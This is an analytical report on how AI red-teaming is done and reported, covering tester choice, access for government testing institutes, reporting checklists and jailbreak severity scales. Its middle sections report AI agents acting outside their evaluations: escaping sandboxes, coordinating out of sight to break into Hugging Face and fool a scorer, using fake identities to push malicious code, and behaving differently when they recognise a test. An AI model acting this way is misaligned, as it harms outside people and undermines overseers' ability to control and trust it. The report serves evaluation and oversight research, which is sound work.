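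A company could therefore get a low attack success rate partly through its choice of wording, whether deliberately or by accident. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a rate without knowing the instructions behind it, which is a reasonable point, though strongly stated.

The size of the effect is less certain. The group reports that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. But asking for psychological instead of physical harm changes the question as well as its framing. The figures for examples and definitions come from only five original texts, which differed in many other ways, and thousands of attacks based on each text can't separate the effects of those differences, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. They also used no human testers, who can ask what an unclear instruction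 means and, if experienced, may ignore a bad example.

Pay can also direct testers' attention, which is one reason why the drop in jailbreaks reported in Anthropic's later bounties is hard to interpret.

### Ordinary users and capable attackers

Public exercises and expert red teams suit different aims. To find out how a chatbot may harm ordinary users, a developer needs testers who vary in age, language, health, politics and experience with computers, but they don't need to be skilled. If a clumsy tester gets dangerous medical advice without trying, many users probably will too, whereas an expert who knows how to phrase a question may never see it. If a group of users is missing from the team, adding more testers of the usual kind won't make up for its absence.

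A developer who wants to stop capable attackers needs testers with rare skill. The best tester's result matters more than the average, because one person who breaks the safeguards can publish the method. Suppose one person in 500 could break a particular system. A team of 50 people picked at random would have less than a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a crowd as large as the one at DEF CON in 2023 would probably include four or five.

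Those four or five would also need time. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons each took at least 33 hours, about 40 times as long as a session at DEF CON. A large crowd with short sessions is therefore good at finding common, shallow failures but bad at finding deep ones, even if it includes the right people.

The available results suggest success is concentrated in a few people. In Anthropic's challenge, 339 contestants passed the first question and only four of them finished. Dark Reading's *DEF CON's AI Village Pits Hackers Against LLMs to Find Flaws* reported that the same Stanford student, who had entered five times, took first and third place at DEF CON in 2023. His result could reflect practice as much as talent, since five sessions would have given him about four hours instead of 50 minutes. FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5 is clearer evidence, because its expert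 did far better than its random program did with the same techniques.

The organisers of the CAMLIS exercise recruited its team through an online round open to everyone, inviting people from among the top 30 scorers, about 7 percent of those enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues say the team still had a broad mix of backgrounds. But selecting by score favours people who are good at provoking failures over those who would run into them in daily life.

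The languages testers speak matter for both aims. A developer needs Thai speakers to learn how a model treats Thai users. An attacker may also switch to a less common language because the safeguards are weaker there, and even a skilled English-speaking team may miss that attack.

### Who chooses the testers

Even a well-matched team can give a distorted picture if the developer controls the conditions. Developers decide which outsiders to invite, which version they see and how long they have. *Reality Check* and other critiques call for outsiders to do more of the testing, but public events also depend on the companies. The companies whose models were tested at DEF CON in 2023 had agreed to take part, and the owners of the software tested at CAMLIS had applied, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away.

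Developers may also help judge or describe the results. At DEF CON in 2024, representatives of OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports deserved a reward. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the official report on the 2023 contest. Some of that report's authors worked at Cohere and Google, which had models in the contest, and partners saw the text before publication. Readers therefore have to trust people with an interest in the outcome, although such arrangements can prevent factual errors and nothing suggests that anyone suppressed a finding.

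Confidentiality also limits outside checks. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the US government partner behind the CAMLIS exercise or the four software owners, so those companies' customers can't learn whether the products they use were tested. A tester who signs a confidentiality agreement may find a serious flaw and be unable to warn the people who use the product. Developers have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since publishing a working attack before they fix the flaw would help criminals, but that reason no longer applies once the fix works.

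### The model released without UK testing

Government institutes seem to solve part of this problem because they don't depend on the developer for money, but they still depend on it for access. Because of this, AISI lost its chance in September 2026 to test one of the most capable models before release.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Claude Fable 5.1, to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

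Anthropic gave little explanation. Its announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad, according to the Greek report enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Bloomberg reported that AISI received no reason. The restriction to American organisations can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

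A likelier reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. AISI had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its tests weeks earlier, but no public evidence connects that report to the decision.

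AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Neither response explained how the institute would assess a model it couldn't access.

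*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times story citing the Telegraph, reports that the White House withdrew its request in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By December, OpenAI had said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

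Nobody has shown that the missing test let a flaw through. AISI could also attack Fable 5.1 after its release, as any customer could, but by then it was too late to influence the safeguards before launch. The larger problem is that if a company or a foreign government can decide which models an institute sees, the published results cover only the models that someone was willing to submit, and readers can't assume that the others would have done as well.

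#### Would a legal right to test be better?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models, and that changing this would take legislation. Such a law would affect American companies only to the extent that Britain could enforce it. It might also make the tests worse, because AISI's most useful attacks on Anthropic's classifiers relied on inside information and close contact with the company. A company forced to cooperate could share little beyond the model itself.

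This is a serious argument for goodwill, and the difference between AISI's and FAR.AI's results on GPT-5.6 supports it. But a tester that needs a developer's goodwill has a reason not to offend that developer. A legal minimum, such as access to every major model for a fixed period before release, would still let companies offer more.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put more emphasis on spreading testing among more organisations. They want AISI to help private British firms become trusted testers, using its open-source testing software, Inspect, and certification by the national accreditation service. This would make the system less dependent on one institute's access. However, if developers pay the firms that test them, those firms would depend on the developers for income.

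### Testing without an invitation

Some outsiders test models without an invitation from the developer. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models on their own initiative, observes that each time a large company released a new model, the public learned of failures within hours. These testers choose their own targets and are independent of the developer, but a company can close their accounts or threaten them with legal action for breaking its terms of service.

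That risk can stop careful researchers while doing little to deter criminals. For the study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models out. Their main results cover open-weight models, whose licences allow such tests, although they repeated the experiment on one closed model they were authorised to access. Four of the nine co-authors work at Google, so researchers without such connections may well find permission harder to get.

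*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows disclosure rules. Kennedy and colleagues cite the paper in support of outside testing.

The promise not to sue is the easier one to keep, because a company can decide after the fact whether someone acted in good faith. Promising not to ban researchers' accounts is harder, because bans are a safeguard against misuse and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A company could vet researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing its testers again. A university or another independent body could do the vetting instead. Neither promise would give outsiders the internal information that made AISI's attacks so effective.

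## Failures that the tests were not set up to find

In most of the tests described so far, an attacker asked a model for harmful help or planted text to hijack an agent, and the testers recorded whether the safeguards held. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and programmers without being asked to. Evaluators had given them hacking exercises, and the agents went outside the exercises, in some cases apparently without realising it. A jailbreak bounty is unlikely to find this kind of failure, because the user's request is legitimate and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out.

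### The UK institute's own incident

AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a task such as finding protected data. In July 2026 it was comparing a new range with an old one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

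In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says some actions had limited real effects and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* adds that the agents' malware ran in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, but does not say who owned them.

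On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the agents' behaviour went unnoticed for up to three days.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs influenced one another, these counts are not reliable failure rates.

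#### What AISI had tested and assumed

AISI had already studied several related failures. In March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a *sandbox*, the sealed environment they run in, and in April it published a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

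None of these tests clearly covered the July incident. No agent broke out of the sandbox, because AISI had given them all internet access, so even a perfect score on the sandbox benchmark would have given no information about the danger. The agents were cheating in a broad sense, but a test for cheating on a simulated task may not check whether an agent deceives a stranger unconnected to the task.

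AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In a number of runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

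Anthropic had published a warning about the model more than six weeks before the incident. In its June system card, it described Mythos 5 as better behaved than other developers' models, but also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of transgressing. To act on this warning, the evaluators would have had to connect the general tendency with the permissions they were giving the agents.

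### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger incident had happened earlier in July, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. Agents escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They recognised that it was out of bounds,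 but hoped to learn how to fool the program that scored their tasks. Some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had "tested and validated" its test sandbox. The validation didn't cover flaws that nobody yet knew about, and the agents found and combined several. OpenAI also expected the agents to work separately, though it had trained models to cooperate in other settings. Because the test was internal, it ran without OpenAI's product safeguards or the monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

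Staff had seen parts of the problem beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the same software, but according to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the software and resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders who handled the outage didn't know what the message board meant, and treated evidence of a failure as damage to one piece of equipment.

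ExploitGym itself contributed to the incident. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task shows whether an agent will give up or start breaking rules, but ExploitGym scored only whether the agent succeeded.

#### How much do these incidents say about products?

OpenAI has since built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI doesn't give the rates, but a drop of that size is a good reason not to assume the model would behave the same way for ordinary customers as it did in the incident. AISI likewise notes that the public can't use the models in the form it tested, and it has no clear sign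 of similar behaviour outside tests.

Developers also use their models internally, with wide permissions and sometimes fewer safeguards. A red-team evaluation of the finished product doesn't cover that use.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used hindsight during the investigation to improve its monitoring of exactly this behaviour. As with a patched jailbreak, a new variant would be a stronger test.

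The agreed scope of the independent investigation excluded some of the most important questions: how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

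### Agents that took real targets for simulated ones

Simpler mistakes in test setup caused some other incidents. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude was told during an outside firm's evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in an evaluation involving the security company Irregular. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw in a real website, which OpenAI says the model believed was part of the exercise.

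When an agent attacks a real website because the testers told it everything was simulated, it has mostly followed instructions. The main failure is in the test environment, which nobody had checked well enough.

AISI's incident is harder to explain this way. In reasoning logs quoted by Herald Business, Mythos 5 first considered that the whole internet might be simulated, then concluded that GitHub and the consequences were probably real, and carried on. AISI, however, calls the evidence mixed and says it can't determine exactly when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

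### Tests that look for unauthorised action

Testers can find this kind of failure once they include it in the threat model. On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that looked for unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people will install. The exercise was simulated, so the attacks could not hurt anyone. Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

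The same week, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This failure didn't require a malicious user, and it was enough to stop a release, which none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024 had done.

Developers still decide what to do about the failures a test finds. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its result. The classifiers and other protections in the product may justify the release, but a test with the classifiers off can't show whether they do.

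A simulation also covers only the failures that its designers think of. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and researchers looked for sabotage of safety research. Such sabotage is a serious risk even without a malicious user, but a model could have passed every one of these tests and still have tried to deceive a programmer on GitHub.

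### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may notice it is in one. AISI calls it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. To reduce it, AISI built a more realistic setting that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company.

Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some precautions by AISI, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

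The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's measurement of how often Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, suspected it was being tested. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those in which the model might resist a shutdown.

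Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, whatever it would do otherwise. The runs in which it suspects one then provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. If 1,000 runs are clean but the model suspected a test in 29 percent of them, only 710 count. By the rule of three, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.42 percent.

The uneven distribution could weaken the evidence much more. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of those runs concern shutdown and the model suspects a test in 90 of them. The ten remaining clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, compared with about 3 percent if all 100 had counted. An average of 29 percent could therefore hide a serious gap where a clean result matters most.

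This calculation may be too pessimistic, because suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, or too optimistic, because testers don't see every case of suspicion. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its awareness of being evaluated into words. A better check is to run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the scenario becomes more convincing, the original clean result overstated the model's safety.

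Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would in real use, much as a person might in a video game. A high attack rate in an obvious simulation may therefore overstate how often the agent would attack real targets.

This problem has already complicated the aftermath of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. But Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, the better results are weak evidence that the aggressive behavior has been fixed.

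### When red teaming overstates the danger

Tests against malicious users can also overstate the risk. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT (2026) argue that red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful text appears. The testers don't learn whether anyone could use the text, and they rarely check what an attacker could have done with a web search. If a chatbot reveals something that a quick search would have found, the testers record a failure even though the attacker has gained almost nothing.

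Vaccaro and colleagues claim only that the difference goes unmeasured, not that red teams exaggerate danger overall. Stopping early can also make a model look safer than it is, because the testers never see whether it would correct a novice's mistakes over several weeks. Those corrections might help the novice more than any single answer.

Companies' safety policies depend on this comparison. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. An attack success rate can't measure that. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta don't measure it well either, because of small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

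One proposal is to measure *harmful capability uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. Some participants would attempt a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and others with the model's help. The model would also do the task alone, to show whether people add anything to its answer or merely pass it on. The uplift ratio is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing.

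Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to choose safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a safe task predict results on other, similar tasks. This is a sensible precaution, but extrapolating from safe tasks to the real crime will always rest partly on judgement.

The studies would also need to be fairly large. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, for example a ratio of 5. A standard approximation gives about 77 people per group if 5 percent of people succeed without the model and 25 percent with it, and about 467 per group if the rates are 1 and 5 percent. A smaller study that finds no significant uplift could have missed a real one, just as a test with too few prompts could miss a failure. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers who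 claim safety to show that any uplift lies within limits they set in advance.

The ratio also has weaknesses. It is the same whether the model raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent or from 10 to 50 percent, though the danger may be very different. And if nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study this could easily be a false alarm. Suppose none of 20 people succeed with a search engine and one of 20 succeeds with the model. No successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. And if only one person succeeded, that person would be in the model group half the time even if the model made no difference.

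The result also depends on which tools the control group may use. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic argued that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That argument compared the models but did not measure what a person could achieve with each. A new model might help a novice far more than a web search does and still add nothing to what a rival chatbot already offers. A regulator deciding whether to restrict that model would need to compare it with the rival, while someone estimating the total risk from chatbots would need to compare it with web search.

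## How red-team findings should be reported

Several disagreements over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would be easier to settle if the developers had published a few more numbers. Anthropic could have said how many variants of Amazon's request its repaired classifier had been tested on, and OpenAI could have said how many rounds of testing AISI had run.

Outsiders have wanted such details for years. At a CSET workshop on AI testing in December 2024, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red teaming had no established best practices and asked for more openness. Gray Swan (2026), which tests models privately for developers and also publicly, complained that much of the data from developers' own tests remains private.

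### What two system cards include and omit

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 appeared a month apart, and both describe unusually large tests. The table compares their accounts of the cyber safeguards.

| | Fable 5 (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed misuse | Offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware | A chain of steps towards a serious attack |
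| Testers | Bounty hunters, AISI, several firms, Anthropic's attack program | AISI, four private organisations, OpenAI's attack programs |
| Access | Bounty hunters couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back after a block | AISI saw the safety reasoner's thinking, the policy wording and live classifier results |
| Effort | Attempts, hours or days for most tests | Over 700,000 GPU hours for the automated search; "hours" for many of AISI's jailbreaks |
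| Success criterion | One offensive task, or a universal jailbreak | For private testers, forbidden output on "multiple examples"; for AISI, no exact threshold |
| Version tested | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Successive versions before launch |
| Position at launch | AISI was still developing its attack | OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks; AISI expected to find similar ones |

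Anthropic gives the better account of effort, but OpenAI is more open about a bad result, reporting that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. Readers can't tell from the two cards which safeguards are harder to break, because one company mainly counts attempts and the other mainly counts computing time.

Where a finding appears in a long document also matters. OpenAI opens its card with the six most important things to know. It includes the fact that its safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, but leaves out the universal jailbreaks found by AISI, the most successful outside testers. An official who read only that summary would not learn about them. OpenAI also writes there that the new safeguards can cause "friction for benign users", but doesn't say how many harmless requests they block.

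Developers can report more than this. In its January 2026 paper on the weapons classifiers, Anthropic reported the top reward, the number of attempts, the pass mark, the type of judge and the share of ordinary traffic refused for each version. Readers can see most of the weaknesses in those results only because Anthropic published these details.

### A reporting list

The following list combines CSET's recommendations with advice from measurement researchers and with good practice in recent tests.

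1. State what the test was meant to measure and which attacker it assumed. CSET observes that people tend to hear a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe. A stated aim makes that mistake harder.

2. Describe the testers, their access and their instructions. Readers need to know how many people took part, which skills and languages they had, and what inside information they received. The instructions matter because Feffer and colleagues found that success rates changed with the wording.

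3. Say who paid, what earned a reward and who controlled publication. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Its private evaluations are a different matter, so readers should know which type they are looking at.

4. Give the effort in people, hours, attempts and computing time, separately for each type of harm. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. An average of the two would describe neither.

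5. List the kinds of attack that testers tried and the kinds they left out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts published jailbreaks into eight categories and promises at least one specific type of attack from each. It explicitly doesn't claim to cover every type.

6. Define success, including the number of tries. A rate for one try can't be compared with a rate for the best of 392, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* labels its weapons results as the chance of a break "within one attempt", which at least prevents that confusion.

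7. Measure the judge's errors. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and gave a fifth of them to two people independently, to see how often humans agreed with each other. The labellers were red-teamers and not experts in weapons, so the check covers whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct.

8. Identify the exact version, date and settings. FAR.AI lists how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. OpenAI states that its standard jailbreak evaluation tests GPT-5.6 without the classifiers that protect the product, and calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

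9. Test comparison versions. CSET suggests always including the model without its safeguards, since otherwise a failed attack may only show that the model lacked the ability. Kaur's planted flaws provide the opposite check, on whether the testers can find a weakness that is there.

10. Report partial successes, repairs and retests. A technique that unlocks six questions out of eight is worth knowing about even if the threshold is eight. Retests should include new variants. CSET also suggests measuring how much a tester must change a prompt to get past successive versions of the safeguards.

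11. Give the share of harmless requests that the same version refused. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each one with a harmless counterpart and gives every model a separate score for unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also counts both.

Separate rates for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals are better than one combined score. A combined score fixes how much weight each gets, and a hospital and a regulator may want very different balances between them.

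Developers should already have most of this information, and little of it would help an attacker. But a detailed list of untested languages, for example, could show attackers where to start, so a developer might reasonably give that list only to a government institute.

#### Predictions that someone can check later

Developers could also report what they expect to happen after release. OpenAI has begun to do this for ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and used the results to forecast how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules. It expected about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers.

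OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the simulated violation rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, and larger errors occurred mainly for rare violations. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had changed the method since then.

This approach works for ordinary conversations because there are many of them and they change slowly. Attackers adapt to the safeguards, so their past behaviour is a poorer guide to what they will do next. A developer could still predict, for instance, that outside experts will need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and then publish how long they took. Readers could then learn whether the developer's confidence tends to be justified.

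### One sentence, rewritten

"No universal jailbreak was found in 1,000 hours" is a typical summary of a red-team evaluation. It leaves out nearly everything on the list. Here is how a developer might rewrite it, with invented details:

> In May, 40 experienced security testers attacked the version of the model that customers use, with all its safeguards on. They worked by hand and in English for about 1,000 hours in total, made 60,000 attempts and saw only what a customer sees. The most persistent tester spent 70 hours. The developer offered $20,000 for any technique that drew harmful answers to at least eight of ten unpublished questions about cyberattacks, and smaller sums for partial success. No technique worked on eight questions, but one worked on six and three others on one or two. A language model judged the answers, and it had missed 10 percent of the harmful ones in a sample that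 experts checked. In a separate exercise, five of eight testers found a weakness that the developer had planted. The safeguards refused 0.2 percent of ordinary requests. The developer has since retrained a classifier to block the four techniques, but nobody has tested the new classifier against variants. These results support the claim that a skilled person working by hand in English would probably not find a universal cyber jailbreak for the May version within a week. They do not rule out such a jailbreak, and they do not show how the safeguards would perform against automated attacks, in other languages or on questions about biological weapons, or whether the retrained version is as strong as the old one.

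The "within a week" figure comes from the rule of three. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, one person working a 40-hour week would have about an 11 percent chance of finding one in the first week, and a team of ten would find one in less than a week on average. The calculation treats every hour as an independent try, which makes the result look better than it is.

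Four paragraphs are too long for most readers and for any headline, but one sentence can keep the most important facts: "Forty skilled testers, working by hand in English for 1,000 hours, found no universal jailbreak but four narrower ones, and nobody has fully tested the repairs." It is about three times as long as the original but much harder to misread.

Later accounts can omit a finding's conditions even when the original researchers state them clearly. Timm and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under "either" of two search strategies. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release about the same test, changes this to "any search strategy" and says near the top that the two models "did not fail once". The test counted only universal jailbreaks, so some techniques may still have worked on a few requests.

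### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Even with complete reporting, an official who hears of a new jailbreak still has to work out how serious it is. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws in programs. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic disagreed sharply about the importance of Amazon's finding.

#### Anthropic's draft scale

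Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks when it redeployed Fable 5 in July. The scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. *Capability gain* is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. If only a few of its many answers work, the score falls, because the attacker needs the expertise to pick them out. *Breadth* is the number of different tasks or targets the technique works on. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little work and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

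If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak as informational. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors may never lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when the example assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The rating therefore drops to informational, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

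The scale measures how much danger a jailbreak adds, which is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first but doesn't show how much danger there is overall. If one company released a powerful hacking model without safeguards, the same jailbreaks of every other company's models would receive lower ratings the next day, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point, on any of the four axes, multiplies the risk by the same factor, say three. Adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. Expected harm does work roughly like this, since a technique that gives twice the help to twice as many attackers should do about four times the damage. But Anthropic hasn't shown that a point is worth the same on all four axes.

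Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams use them because they can't determine either from a severity score alone. Anthropic's draft combines severity and likelihood into one score, so a reader who sees only "medium" can't tell whether a technique is very harmful but hard to find, or less harmful but widely available online.

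It also matters that Anthropic wrote the draft. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as part of a bid to set rules for the whole industry, though the article also calls the Fable 5 bypass minor at most. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, the capability gain would be zero, and the finding that took the model offline for weeks would be rated informational. Before giving it that rating, an assessor would have to check that the technique gained nothing on harder targets.

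#### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony in June 2026. Late in 2026 it released its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

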